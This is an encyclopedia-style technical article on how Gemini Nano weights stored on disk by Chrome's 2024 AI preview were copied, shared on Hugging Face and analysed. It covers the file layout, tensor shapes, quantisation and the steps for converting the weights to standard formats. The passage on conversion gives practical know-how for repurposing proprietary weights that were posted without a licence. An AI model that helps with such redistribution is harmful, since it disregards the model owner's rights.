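# Extraction of Gemini Nano weights from Google Chrome's built-in AI features in 2024

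## Gemini Nano and Chrome's 2024 developer preview

Gemini Nano is the smallest of the Gemini language models, which Google introduced in December 2023. In mid-2024 Google began testing it in desktop versions of its Chrome browser. Chrome downloaded the model to the user's computer, and web developers could send it text and get text back through an experimental browser interface called the Prompt API. Google's instructions for developers described no other way to access the model, but it was stored on disk as a file. Developers found the file, copied it and posted the copies on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One of them, wave-on-discord, noted in *gemini nano extracted from chrome* that the model was "loadable through mediapipe". MediaPipe is a free Google toolkit for running language models in web pages and apps, so the copy could run without Chrome's built-in AI features.

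### What a language model consists of

A language model's files consist mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. The weights are stored in named arrays called tensors, each of which might hold, for example, one matrix from one layer. To process text, the model also needs a tokenizer, which has a fixed vocabulary of numbered words and word fragments, called tokens, and rules for splitting text into them. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, a token is usually about four characters long.

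The runtime is the software that loads the weights and carries out the model's computation. It looks up a row of weights for each incoming token, passes the results through the layers in a series of matrix multiplications, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Then it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Two settings usually control which token it picks. Top-K limits the choice to the K highest-scoring tokens, and temperature sets how often the runtime picks a lower-scoring token.

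A runtime can run any model whose architecture it supports, meaning the number, shape and order of the layers, regardless of who trained the model. In *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite*, Sherwood and Lee (March 2024) announced that MediaPipe would run four families of openly available models: Google's own Gemma, Phi 2, Falcon and Stable LM. A developer converts the weights to a TFLite file, Google's format for models that run on devices (since renamed LiteRT), and any weights that match one of the four architectures will work. Gemini Nano was not on the list. Sherwood and Lee sent Android developers who wanted it to AICore, a system service that manages the model and gives apps only an interface. The people who copied the Nano file from Chrome instead ran it with MediaPipe, Google's open tool for open models.

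Some models also come with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the base model for one task. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix W in the base model fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B × A. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it holds about 4.2 million weights, while B and A, with an inner dimension of 8, together hold about 33,000. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to download, but it only works with the base model it was trained on. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), every new version of Chrome's base model needs a new set of LoRA weights.

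Quantisation makes a model with billions of weights small enough for a laptop or phone by storing each weight in fewer bits. Training software usually keeps each weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point number. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a program picks a scale factor s for a block of weights and replaces each weight w with the whole number q, from −8 to 7, for which s × q is closest to w. If s is 0.02 and a weight is 0.093, dividing gives 4.65, so the program stores 5. Software that later reads the file multiplies 5 by 0.02 to get 0.10, a step called dequantisation. The result is a floating-point number again, but the original 0.093 can't be recovered from the file.

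Quantising the weights reduces memory use and makes the model faster, as well as shrinking the download. Sherwood and Lee explain that the speed of text generation is limited by how quickly weights arrive from memory, so the runtime reads them in their 4-bit or 8-bit form and dequantises them during the multiplication. Processing the prompt is limited by arithmetic instead, so it is faster to dequantise the weights first. Memory limits can also prevent a model from running at all. Sherwood and Lee could get only one of their models, a 4-bit version of Gemma 2B, to run on iOS.

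### The model

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), Google's technical report on the first generation, describes three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones and similar devices. All are Transformer decoders, the standard design for models that write text one token at a time, and the team trained them to handle a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of 32,000 tokens. Nano came in two versions, Nano-1 with 1.8 billion weights for devices with little memory and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion for devices with more.

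Google made both versions of Nano by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one instead of learning from raw text alone. The Gemini Team also trained its smaller models on far more text than is usual for their size, accepting longer training to get better answers from models that need little compute to run. Nano's weights therefore contain some of the results of a training effort that used much more compute than the model's size suggests.

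For deployment Google quantised Nano to 4 bits. The effect on size is simple multiplication, leaving out scale factors and other extras:

| Version | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1 | 1.8 billion | 3.6 GB | 1.8 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Nano-2 | 3.25 billion | 6.5 GB | 3.25 GB | 1.6 GB |

The weights file in one of the Hugging Face copies, wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano*, is 1.78 GB. That is about right for Nano-2 at 4 bits, with some room for scale factors and a few tensors at higher precision, but also for Nano-1 at 8 bits, so the size alone doesn't show which version Chrome shipped. Google calls the model only "Gemini Nano" in its instructions for the preview. Another uploader's model card, *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, has the label "Gemini Nano 2", which is consistent with Nano-2 at 4 bits but is not a statement by Google.

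Gemini Nano came to phones first. On the day of the Gemini launch, Google (2023) announced in a post for Android developers that the model would run on the Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. According to Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024), Nano still had few other uses half a year later, and the desktop browser looked like the more ambitious one.

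### The early preview programme

Google announced the Chrome experiment at its I/O developer conference in May 2024 and invited developers to sign up for an early preview, to find out what they would build. *Participate in the Chrome built-in AI experiment* (Baheux and Klepper, 2024) distinguishes task APIs, which do one job such as translation or summarising, from exploratory APIs, which exist to collect ideas and might never launch. The Prompt API was exploratory. It took any instruction in ordinary language, and Google offered it for local prototyping only. Developers could try it on their own machines, but Google did not promise that a public website could ever rely on it.

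*Built-in AI Early Preview Program*, a guide that Baheux, Steiner and Klepper (2024) revised repeatedly from late May to 25 July 2024, gives the setup instructions. Participants first had to install Chrome Dev or Chrome Canary, two pre-release versions of the browser (Canary is the most experimental that Google offers the public). They then had to set two flags, which are switches on a hidden settings page that turn on unfinished features. One flag enabled the on-device model, with an option to bypass Chrome's performance check, and the other enabled the Prompt API. After a restart, Chrome downloaded the model in the background as a component, a part that is updated separately from the browser program.

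The download could take a while. The guide advises leaving the browser open for a few minutes if nothing seems to happen. In *Chrome Prompt Playground*, Willison (2024) describes waiting "an indeterminate amount of time" for a file of about 1.7 GB. He knew it had arrived when he found it in a folder on his Mac.

Baheux and colleagues asked for at least 22 GB of free space on the disk that held the user's Chrome profile, but said that the model needed far less and the rest was a safety margin. They also asked for a graphics processor with at least 4 GB of video memory, an unmetered internet connection, and Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, or Linux. Phones and Chromebooks were not supported. Android Authority reported that the model used 2 GB of video memory on a mid-range desktop PC, half the stated minimum.

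Chrome's Prompt API added a marker to the end of each prompt to signal that it was the model's turn to respond. It also set default values for temperature and top-K, which Baheux and colleagues advised developers not to change. The default context limit was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 English words, although the model's theoretical maximum was 32,000. Baheux and colleagues attribute the lower limit to a trade-off between context size and performance. If a prompt was too long, Chrome dropped the beginning, so a developer who wrote "Translate the following text to English" and then pasted in a long document could lose the instruction. Chrome applied all of this outside the weights, so a copy of the weights file alone lacks the marker, the default settings and the 1,024-token limit.

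Baheux and colleagues at Google told developers to avoid using Gemini Nano for tasks with right or wrong answers, since it might be too small to answer factual questions correctly, and to treat its output as suggestions for a person to review. Android Authority's trial was consistent with this advice. With the internet disconnected, the model replied almost at once and wrote single paragraphs well enough, but it gave no answer to open-ended requests such as an essay. The reporter thought the third-party chat page he was using might be at fault, so the failure is weak evidence about the model itself.

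The guide's first prerequisite was that participants acknowledge Google's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy, which Baheux and colleagues introduced as "key considerations for ethical and safe deployment of AI". This request may have had legal force, but none of the later setup steps technically depended on it. Anyone with a suitable computer who enabled the two flags could get the model.

### Why the weights were on the user's disk

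Google gave several reasons for running the preview's model on users' devices instead of on its own servers, where it runs its larger models. In its 2023 post for Android developers, it listed privacy first and gave the example of a messaging app with end-to-end encryption. The app's operator can't read the messages, so a model on the phone can suggest replies privately, while a model on a server would need the messages to leave the phone in readable form. Local models also work without a connection and avoid the round trip to a data centre.

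Google also told web developers, on its 2024 page about built-in AI, that users' devices could "shoulder some of the processing load", so a site might offer AI features without paying for server processing on each request. That processing uses the user's hardware and battery instead.

The case for building a local model into the browser is that it avoids repeated downloads. Google estimates that even the smallest generative models are about a thousand times the size of the median web page. Websites can't share models with each other, so every site that wanted one would have to make its visitors download a separate copy. A browser can instead download a single model and let all sites use it.

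All of this depends on the complete set of weights being on the user's machine. The runtime needs the weights of every layer to produce each token, and offline it can only read them locally. A chatbot on a server sends its users only text, but Chrome's users received the whole model, which Chrome kept on disk between sessions to avoid downloading nearly 2 GB each time the browser started.

Chrome no longer installs the model in the 2024 copies. In May 2025 Kenji Baheux, a Chrome product manager and co-author of the preview guide, replied to Jax (2025), in *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, by quoting Google's announcement that the next Gemini Nano would share its architecture with Gemma 3n, a model whose weights Google publishes. By August a developer replying to Leung (2025), in *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?*, reported that Chrome listed its model as "v3Nano".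 As of November 2026, according to Google, Chrome tests the computer's graphics performance and then downloads a larger or smaller variant, for example one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights. Each update replaces the entire model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would be slow. The installed models now take up about 4 GB, as Google confirmed to Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models*.

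Thomas Steiner, another co-author of the guide, told Jax that his team sees the model as "more an implementation detail", which the browser may change without developers needing to care. A web page that calls the Prompt API gets whatever model Chrome currently has, while the files on Hugging Face still date from 2024.

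## How the model file was found, copied and shared

The copies on Hugging Face began as an ordinary Chrome update. After a user had set the two preview flags and restarted the browser, an entry named "Optimization Guide On Device Model" appeared on chrome://components, the page where Chrome lists its components. The name comes from the code that handles the model. According to Chromium's *Optimization Guide*, that code connects other parts of the browser to the service that runs models on the device. (Chromium is the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome.)

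### Chrome's component updater

Chromium's *Component Updater* describes components as usually being code libraries or data files. Delivering them separately keeps the browser's installer small and lets Google update them without releasing a new version of Chrome. The drawback is that the rest of the browser must still work when a component is missing. The model suited this kind of delivery because it was nearly 2 GB and only a few developers wanted it.

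Chrome registers its components at or near start-up. Six minutes later, the updater starts checking Google's servers for newer versions, with long pauses between updates, which may explain some of the waiting that early users described. In *Chrome Dev Channel で Gemini Nano をオンデバイス LLM として試す*, the Japanese developer hata could not find the model on the components page at first, but it appeared after a browser restart and a short wait.

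The servers send each component as a CRX file, which is a ZIP archive with a cryptographic signature. Chrome derives the component's ID from the publisher's public key. It computes the key's SHA-256 hash (a 256-bit number that is in practice unique to its input), keeps the first half and writes it in the letters a to p. The signature lets Chrome check who made the package and whether anyone has altered it, but does not hide the contents. Gemini Nano went through the same system. Code in Chromium (2024) watches for an update with the on-device model's ID and reports the number of bytes received to the part of the browser that manages built-in AI.

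The general installer, Chromium (2014) with later revisions, takes over once Chrome has unpacked the archive:

1. Chrome reads the version number in the component's manifest and stops if the number is missing or malformed.
2. It builds a path from the user's component directory, a folder name specific to the component, and the version number.
3. It deletes anything already at that path and moves the unpacked files there.
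4. It runs any checks specific to the component and then notifies the rest of the browser that the component is ready.

None of these steps encrypts the files. However, the code lets a component add its own installation step, so the general installer code is not enough to rule out encryption for Gemini Nano. MediaPipe could load the copied weights, which is better evidence that Chrome had not encrypted them on disk, since MediaPipe could not have loaded encrypted weights.

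Chrome stored Gemini Nano in a component folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel. Each time Chrome starts, it selects one of the version-numbered folders inside a component's folder and deletes the others, so a new model replaces the old one. On Apple computers, Chrome also excludes components from system backups because they can be large and Chrome can download them again. A user who wanted to keep the June 2024 version therefore had to copy it elsewhere.

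### What the folder held

The first upload by wave-on-discord kept the folder's layout, so it shows what Chrome had installed:

| Item | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | 1.78 GB | The model's weights |
| manifest.json | 182 bytes | Name and version of the component |
| manifest.fingerprint | 66 bytes | Identifies the installed package |
| on_device_model_execution_config.pb | 253 bytes | Settings for running the model |
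| _metadata (folder) | not given | Probably signed hashes of the other files |

The three small files total 501 bytes. Chromium's iOS version is "bring-your-own-model", and according to a build file in Chromium (2020), a developer who builds it has to supply a weights file, a manifest and a configuration file. The fingerprint and the metadata folder are not on that list, so they are probably used only for delivery and checking, not for running the model.

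The fingerprint file in wave-on-discord's copy contains "1." followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-256 hash. Chrome reads it when it registers the component. The updater can send only the differences between two versions of a component, but the server must first identify exactly which package the user already has. The fingerprint is probably used for this.

The contents of the configuration file are harder to determine, because Chrome also uses its name for a file with different contents. DEJAN's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* describes a file of the same name, in another folder, that held the prompt for Chrome's scam detection. That prompt instructed the model to act as a scanner of web page text and then answer questions about the page. The file next to the weights was only 253 bytes, enough for two or three sentences at most, so it more likely held basic settings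 than task instructions.

The user wave-on-discord uploaded five files together. Four were outside the metadata folder, so the fifth was inside it. In Chrome packages, the file in that folder is normally a signed list of hashes that the browser can use to detect changed files.

### Finding the file

Chrome kept this folder in its user data directory, which a user can open like any other directory, so nobody had to break any protection to reach it. Willison, who had come across the folder during the download, published its location in a blog post of 3 July 2024. The model card of another early copy, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, gives the location on Windows, where Canary's files are under AppData\Local\Google\Chrome SxS\User Data.

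The card also gives the most direct evidence that the file was readable as it stood. It reproduces a short web page and script from MediaPipe's public examples, with instructions to change one line, the path to the model. The instructions include no password, key or conversion step.

Google's staff have also discussed the file's location openly. In *Removing the model* (Fortmann-Roe, Beaufort and Steiner, 2025), a thread on the preview programme's mailing list, François Beaufort of the Chrome team recommended deleting the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder and gave its full path on his own machine. Steiner added that he had deleted weights.bin or the folder in the past without problems. Chrome still used both names in May 2026, when Android Authority told worried users where to find the file, which had by then grown to between 3 and 4 GB.

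Copying the file did not require membership in Google's preview programme. Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) explains that applicants needed a project idea. Its author only wanted to get a feel for the model, so he or she skipped the application and followed instructions posted on Twitter. The next day, 26 June, Android Authority published similar steps for anyone with Canary 128 or newer.

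### The first copies on Hugging Face

The earliest copy with a known date is the one wave-on-discord uploaded to Hugging Face on 16 June 2024, according to the repository's commit history (its log of changes). That was about a month after Google announced the preview and more than two weeks before Willison's post. Other people may have copied the folder earlier and kept it or passed it on privately.

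The same user, wave-on-discord, posted a second repository, *gemini-nano-adapter*, with a 119 MB file of adapter weights and a 3.38 kB configuration file. It has no manifest or fingerprint, so the adapter probably did not arrive as the same kind of component. A list of links in *magic*, by another Hugging Face user, qwertyjack (2024), dates the last changes to both repositories to 24 June. On their card, wave-on-discord first called the model a base model (one without training to follow instructions) and suggested trying the adapter. By 24 June they had added an update saying that the model seemed to have some instruction tuning after all, and "idk what the adapter is for then".

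A second account, oongaboongahacker, uploaded weights.bin without the manifest or any of the other files. It had probably done so by about 25 June 2024, when adarshxs submitted *Update README.md*, a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). The request added 122 lines to the model card and removed one, and oongaboongahacker accepted it. Most of the card, including the instructions for MediaPipe, therefore seems to be by adarshxs rather than the repository's owner.

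Hugging Face publishes a SHA-256 hash for large files, so copies can be compared without downloading them. *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin* lists a hash beginning bad5926061c8 for the file oongaboongahacker uploaded. That file and wave-on-discord's are both 1.78 GB, so they may well be identical, but a size match to three digits is weak evidence. The fingerprint from wave-on-discord's folder, which begins 12d2b688a831, doesn't help because it seems to identify the whole package rather than the weights file alone. Anyone who has both files can check by computing their hashes.

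Hugging Face did not track downloads for either repository, so it is unclear how far the copies spread. The wave-on-discord repository had 102 likes about five months after its upload, and the oongaboongahacker repository had 19 after about nine months.

### Later copies

People kept copying the model after Google had changed it. In about November 2024, dejanseo posted a folder to the repository *gemini_nano_v1*. It had the same layout as the first upload, but its manifest was one byte longer and its configuration file 16 bytes longer than wave-on-discord's. The first uploads held only the model and its accompanying files, while this repository also included optimization_guide_internal.dll, a 7.62 MB Windows library of Chrome program code. Judging by its name, the library belongs to the part of the Optimization Guide that Google leaves out of the public Chromium source.

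The same account, dejanseo, had a newer model by about the same time. The weights file it uploaded (*gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*) is 3.17 GB, and its hash begins cfa63b573b9f. It is nearly 1.8 times the size of the June file, so it can't be the same file under another name. On 12 January 2026, another user, SanFengLee, proposed adding six files to a repository called gemini-nano-from-chrome (*Upload 6 files*). Each new version of the model was as easy to copy as the last because Chrome continued to store it in the same way.

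### Browser version and model version

Several of these copies are labeled with the browser's version instead of the model's. The number 128.0.6557.0 in the title of the second card is a version of Chrome Canary. The model had its own version number, which hata saw as 2024.6.5.2205 on the components page in mid-2024. The first part looks like a date, 5 June 2024, which would make that package eleven days old when wave-on-discord uploaded their copy.

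Since Google updates components and the browser on separate schedules, one build of Canary can have different models at different times, and two browser builds can share a model. hata, for example, was using Chrome Dev, not Canary. The second card adds to the confusion between browser and component version numbers by listing a browser version above 128 as a requirement and then giving a path with "[version]" in it, which under the installer's rules is the component's version. A later conversion of the weights, *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, used the browser's version number in the model's name.

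The manifest in wave-on-discord's copy includes the component's number. oongaboongahacker's copy has no manifest, so the hash is the only reliable way to identify the model.

### What the uploaders said about ownership

The card on wave-on-discord's main repository has no licence and doesn't mention ownership. The card on oongaboongahacker's has a "License" heading, under which the writer says "I dont own shit", adds that they just extracted the weights, and links to Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Given how the card came about, the "I" could be either adarshxs or oongaboongahacker. The policy restricts what people may do with Google's models, but it isn't a licence to redistribute them. The card also contains the text of the open-source Apache licence, which comes with MediaPipe's sample code and covers only that code.

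Later uploaders had no firmer information about the licence. One of them reposted the model with an exact copy of the card, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, including its disclaimer. According to the card of the later conversion, nobody knows which licence applies.

### "Extraction", "leak" or "copy"

The uploaders said "extracted", and the word is still used, though it suggests more work than they had to do. The weights were never in the Chrome program itself, although Browsertech Digest wrote of an "unofficial dump" of weights from "the Chrome binary". Chrome downloaded them separately and unpacked the archive automatically. In computer security, "model extraction" usually means reconstructing a model from its answers to a large number of queries. Nobody did that here, and it would have produced only an approximation of the original model, while a copied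 file has the same weights.

Google sent the file to anyone who switched on two settings in Chrome, a free browser. The word "leak" is accurate in that weights Google had not published became available to everyone, but a leak normally involves a person with privileged access or a security failure, and this case involved neither.

Users copied the model file from their computers and, more consequentially, posted it where anyone could download it, without a stated licence from Google. Some then took the individual tensors out of weights.bin, a step that the word "extraction" describes better than it describes the copying.

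## What the weights file contained

The name weights.bin didn't indicate the file's format, since the extension .bin only means that a file holds binary data. According to the model card *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, the model "seems to be of the TFLite model format". The card's writer didn't explain how they knew, but anyone can check with a program that displays raw bytes, because a TFLite file has the letters TFL3 in its fifth to eighth bytes. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes the same check on the files of SafetyCore, an Android service, where researchers used those four letters to find the model quickly. MediaPipe also loaded the Chrome file, which was another sign that the file was TFLite, the format MediaPipe takes.

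### What the file records and what the runtime supplies

TFLite files are built on FlatBuffers, a general format for structured data. A program that reads one needs a schema, which is a list of the tables and fields the file can have. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, publishes the schema for TFLite. The main tables are:

- **Tensors:** each has a name, a number type, a shape and a pointer to its data.
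- **Buffers:** these hold the data itself, mostly weights.
- **Operators:** these are the steps of the computation in order, such as a matrix multiplication, each with its input and output tensors.
- **Metadata:** this is space for anything else a developer wants to include.

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) describes an ordinary TFLite file as storing the weights together with the computation graph, which consists of the operators and the tensors that connect them. A general-purpose runtime can execute such a file without knowing in advance what kind of model it is.

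The Gemini Nano file seems to use the same container, with little or no graph. The most detailed evidence is a converter that developers discussed in *Oh man*, a Hugging Face thread opened by BoscoTheDog. A developer called ethanc8 had written a script to read the file and save its tensors in another format. The only version posted in full in the thread is a later rewrite by an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the person who posted it added, "I don't know if it works." It is therefore weak evidence about how to convert the weights correctly. Its tensor names and exact sizes are more useful, because they must originally have come from the file, and their total can be checked.

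The converter reads the file differently from an ordinary TFLite model. It takes the first number in each tensor's shape field as a length in bytes, so the file apparently describes a matrix as a flat list of numbers, without its row and column counts. It looks for scale factors in separate tensors whose names end in "_quantized_scale", although the schema has a dedicated field for them. It finds the weights by their position in the file, outside the FlatBuffers structure. TensorFlow's schema allows this for models over 2 GB, though the Nano file was slightly smaller.

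The converter never reads the operators, but this is only weak evidence that the file lacked a complete graph, since a program that only extracts weights doesn't need one. The way MediaPipe worked in 2024 is better evidence. Sherwood and Lee limited it to four architectures, which would make little sense if each file contained a complete graph. In *Help converting tflite models with mediapipe*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user's conversion script for Gemma 2B has to specify the model type, "GEMMA_2B", and supply a vocabulary file along with the weights. The runtime apparently used its own code to build the graph for a known model type and then filled in the weights.

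MediaPipe also ran Nano, which was not one of the four, so its code must have been able to build Nano's graph too, perhaps from settings in the file's metadata. The model card *Gemini Nano Safetensors* uses the label "GEMINI_XS", which may be the internal name for this model type, but the card doesn't give the label's origin.

The file almost certainly also included the tokenizer. The web page in the first uploaders' instructions accepts ordinary text after loading only the MediaPipe runtime and one model file, weights.bin. MediaPipe's four listed models come from different developers and don't share a vocabulary, so the runtime needs the right vocabulary for each model, and the page loads no other file that could supply it.

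Leaving the graph to the runtime makes it easier to use one set of weights for both processing a prompt and generating text. Sherwood and Lee explain that these two tasks would traditionally need separate set-ups, each managing its own resources, and that they changed the software so that both could share the weights. Google has since moved to a more general converter, which translates the model's architecture along with the weights, according to its *Convert PyTorch GenAI models for on-device inference*.

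### Tensor names and shapes

The tensor names follow a regular pattern. Those in the model's layers begin with "params.lm.transformer.x_layers_", followed by the number of the layer and the tensor's function, such as "self_attention.q". The converter in BoscoTheDog's thread works out the shapes from these names and the number of weights in each tensor:

| Tensor | Function | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
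| self_attention.q | Queries | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| self_attention.k | Keys | 256 × 2,048 | 524,288 |
| self_attention.v | Values | 256 × 2,048 | 524,288 |
| self_attention.post | Attention output | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| ff_layer.ffn_layer1_gate | Feed-forward gate | 12,288 × 2,048 | 25,165,824 |
| ff_layer.ffn_layer1 | Feed-forward expansion | 12,288 × 2,048 | 25,165,824 |
| ff_layer.ffn_layer2 | Feed-forward output | 2,048 × 12,288 | 25,165,824 |
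| softmax.logits_ffn | Embedding (one for the whole model) | 256,128 × 2,048 | 524,550,144 |

A matrix's length doesn't determine its shape. For example, a matrix of length 25,165,824 could be 12,288 × 2,048 or 6,144 × 4,096. The normalisation tensors, which rescale the numbers between steps, narrow the possibilities. They have 2,048 entries each, so the model's width, the count of numbers representing each token inside a layer, is 2,048. One side of every matrix has to match that.

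Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the first three matrices turn a token's 2,048 numbers into a query, a key and a value. The runtime compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then adds up the values of all these tokens, giving more weight to closer matches. The output matrix converts the result back into 2,048 numbers. In the feed-forward part, two matrices, one of them called the gate, each expand the token to 12,288 numbers. The runtime applies a simple curve called an activation function to the gate's numbers and multiplies each result by the corresponding number from the other matrix. The last matrix reduces the product to 2,048 numbers.

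The embedding has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Its name refers to the final step, where the model scores every possible next token, but the converter also uses it as the table for incoming tokens. The converter recognises only one matrix of this size.

### Counting the weights

The four attention matrices in a layer have 9,437,184 weights and the three feed-forward matrices have 75,497,472, which makes 84,934,656 per layer. The converter simply processes every tensor it finds, so its code doesn't give the number of layers. The total on the *Gemini Nano Safetensors* card, 3.24 billion weights, fits only one whole number. With the embedding included, 31 layers would give 3.16 billion and 33 would give 3.33 billion, while 32 layers give:

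32 × 84,934,656 + 524,550,144 = 3,242,459,136

The normalisation tensors add at most a few hundred thousand weights. A second conversion, QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, is a 6.49 GB file with two bytes per weight, which also comes to about 3.24 billion weights. Both conversions started from Chrome's file, so their agreement confirms only that the list of tensors is complete.

*Gemini* lists 3.25 billion weights for Nano-2. This figure comes from Google, independently of the file, and is probably rounded. It is within 0.3% of the count, so the count rules out Nano-1, which the file size alone did not. The model was Nano-2 or a later revision of the same size.

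### Accounting for 1.78 GB

At exactly 4 bits per weight, 3.24 billion weights would take up 1.62 GB, but the file that wave-on-discord uploaded is 1.78 GB. The tensor types offer an explanation. TensorFlow's schema lists 18 of them, and the converter handles three: 32-bit floating-point numbers, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. Some of the matrices were therefore probably stored at 8 bits. The code doesn't identify which, but the possible totals differ enough to compare:

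| Matrices stored at 8 bits, with the rest at 4 | Size before extras |
|---|---|
| None | 1.62 GB |
| Attention | 1.77 GB |
| Embedding | 1.88 GB |
| Attention and embedding | 2.03 GB |
| All | 3.24 GB |

Storing the attention weights at 8 bits gives the closest match, and the scale factors, normalisation tensors and tokenizer account for the rest. The scale factors take up about 5 MB if each matrix row has one 32-bit factor, and the normalisation tensors take up about 1 MB. QuietImpostor's conversion includes a 4.24 MB tokenizer file. If the tokenizer inside weights.bin is about that size, the total is 1.78 GB.

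This calculation uses the shapes from one copy and the file size from another, so it is valid only if both copies contain the same model. They probably do, since the *Gemini Nano Safetensors* card lists the same component version, dated 5 June 2024, that hata saw in Chrome around the time of wave-on-discord's upload.

The match is still an inference from a rounded total, and other arrangements fit equally well. The attention matrices of all 32 layers have 301,989,888 weights, as do the feed-forward matrices of any four layers, so storing either group at 8 bits would give exactly the same file size. The file size also depends on the number of scale factors. In *Android Local LLM Inference*, the engineer xckevin recommends one for every 32 weights in models with about 2 billion weights. At 32 bits each, that would add about 400 MB to this file and make even an all-4-bit version too large.

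The attention matrices are more likely to be the 8-bit ones. According to xckevin, they lose more accuracy from quantisation than the feed-forward matrices, so developers often store attention at 8 bits and feed-forward at 4. Google had already mixed the two precisions in a similar model, the "int4" version of Gemma 2B that Sherwood and Lee tested. Anyone with the file can check by listing the type of each tensor, which is 9 for 8-bit integers and 17 for 4-bit.

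### Comparison with Gemma 2B

Google had released a close relative of Nano four months earlier. Gemma is a family of open-weight models that the Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma*, describes as based on the research and technology behind Gemini. The smaller of the first two models, Gemma 2B, has several of the same dimensions:

| | Gemini Nano in Chrome, June 2024 | Gemma 2B, first generation |
|---|---|---|
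| Embedding | 256,128 × 2,048 | 256,128 × 2,048 |
| Query and attention output matrices | 2,048 × 2,048 | 2,048 × 2,048 |
| Key and value matrices | 256 × 2,048 | 256 × 2,048 |
| Feed-forward width | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 32 | 18 |
| Total weights | 3.24 billion | 2.51 billion |

The Gemma Team gives the feed-forward width as 32,768, which makes the models look less alike than they are. That figure adds the widths of the gate and expansion matrices, which are 16,384 each. The published total confirms this. If each of the 18 layers has three 16,384 × 2,048 matrices, attention weights and two normalisation tensors, and there is one more normalisation tensor at the end, the model has 1,981,884,416 weights outside the embedding, exactly the number the team reports.

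The attention matrices and the embedding have the same shapes in Gemini Nano and Gemma 2B. Nano has 32 layers to Gemma 2B's 18, and each has a narrower feed-forward part. Nano appears to be a different design built from the same team's components. The two models are not interchangeable, because a program written for Gemma 2B would have the wrong number of layers for Nano's weights, and the feed-forward matrices would not fit.

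Even matrices with matching shapes can't be swapped between Gemma and Nano. A model's layers are trained together, so an attention matrix from Gemma would receive inputs in Nano that it wasn't trained on. The vocabularies might not match either. Gemma uses a subset of Gemini's tokenizer, and two vocabularies of the same size can still assign different words to the same row.

QuietImpostor hoped the second conversion would be "easier to get working as a Gemma2 model", the next generation of the family. Gemma 2 is a worse match in some ways. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 590,118,912 embedding weights for the 2B model, which for the same vocabulary means a width of 2,304 instead of 2,048. A developer can change the width in a settings file, but the Gemma 2 code also normalises both the input and the output of each part of a layer, limits some attention to the last 4,096 tokens and caps the size of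 certain intermediate numbers. The conversion would work properly only if Nano did the same.

### What the shapes leave open

Several of these design choices, including the number of attention heads, have no weights of their own, so they can't be read from the tensor sizes. A model usually splits its queries into groups, called heads, and compares each group with the keys separately. Nano's 2,048 query numbers could be 8 heads of 256, 16 of 128 or 32 of 64. Its 256 key numbers would then be one, two or four sets of keys for the query heads to share. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) shows that Gemma 2B uses 8 heads of 256 with a single shared set of keys. Nano may well do the same, since its matrices have the same shapes.

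The activation function is also uncertain. The name "ffn_layer1_gate" shows that Nano has a gate, but not which function the runtime applies to it. Gemma uses GeGLU, but other models with matrices of the same shape use different functions.

How Nano encodes the order of tokens is harder to determine. Some models have a trained table with a row for each position. The converter has no name for such a table, so Nano probably calculates positions instead. Gemma does this by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Several other methods also need no weights, so the file doesn't show which one Nano uses.

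MediaPipe's code already handled all these details for Nano, so people who used it didn't need to know them. Developers who wanted to run the weights in other software had to find them out or guess, and a wrong guess might not cause an error. If a program splits the queries into 16 heads when the model was trained with 8, the matrices still load and multiply, but the output is nonsense.

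## Converting the file to standard formats

Most programs for running models locally couldn't open weights.bin because they expect formats such as safetensors, GGUF (used by llama.cpp) or ONNX. BoscoTheDog had started the Hugging Face thread about Nano to ask whether the model could run without MediaPipe in Transformers.js, Hugging Face's software for running models in a browser. One participant offered to make an ONNX version if somebody could first "get a gemma model running with those weights". That meant converting Chrome's file into ordinary tensors and then finding code that could use them.

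### From packed bytes to named tensors

The converter in that thread handles one tensor at a time. The gate matrix of a single layer, with its 25,165,824 weights, is a convenient example. If Google stored it at 4 bits, the steps are:

1. **Read.** The program looks up where the matrix starts in the file and how long it is, which here is 12,582,912 bytes, with two weights in each byte.
2. **Unpack.** It splits every byte into two numbers from 0 to 15 and subtracts 8 from each, giving whole numbers from −8 to 7.
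3. **Scale.** It multiplies each number by the right scale factor, which it finds in a separate tensor.
4. **Restore the shape.** It arranges the flat list of results into 12,288 rows of 2,048.
5. **Rename.** It replaces Google's name for the matrix with one that other software recognises.
6. **Save.** It writes the matrix to a safetensors file along with all the others.

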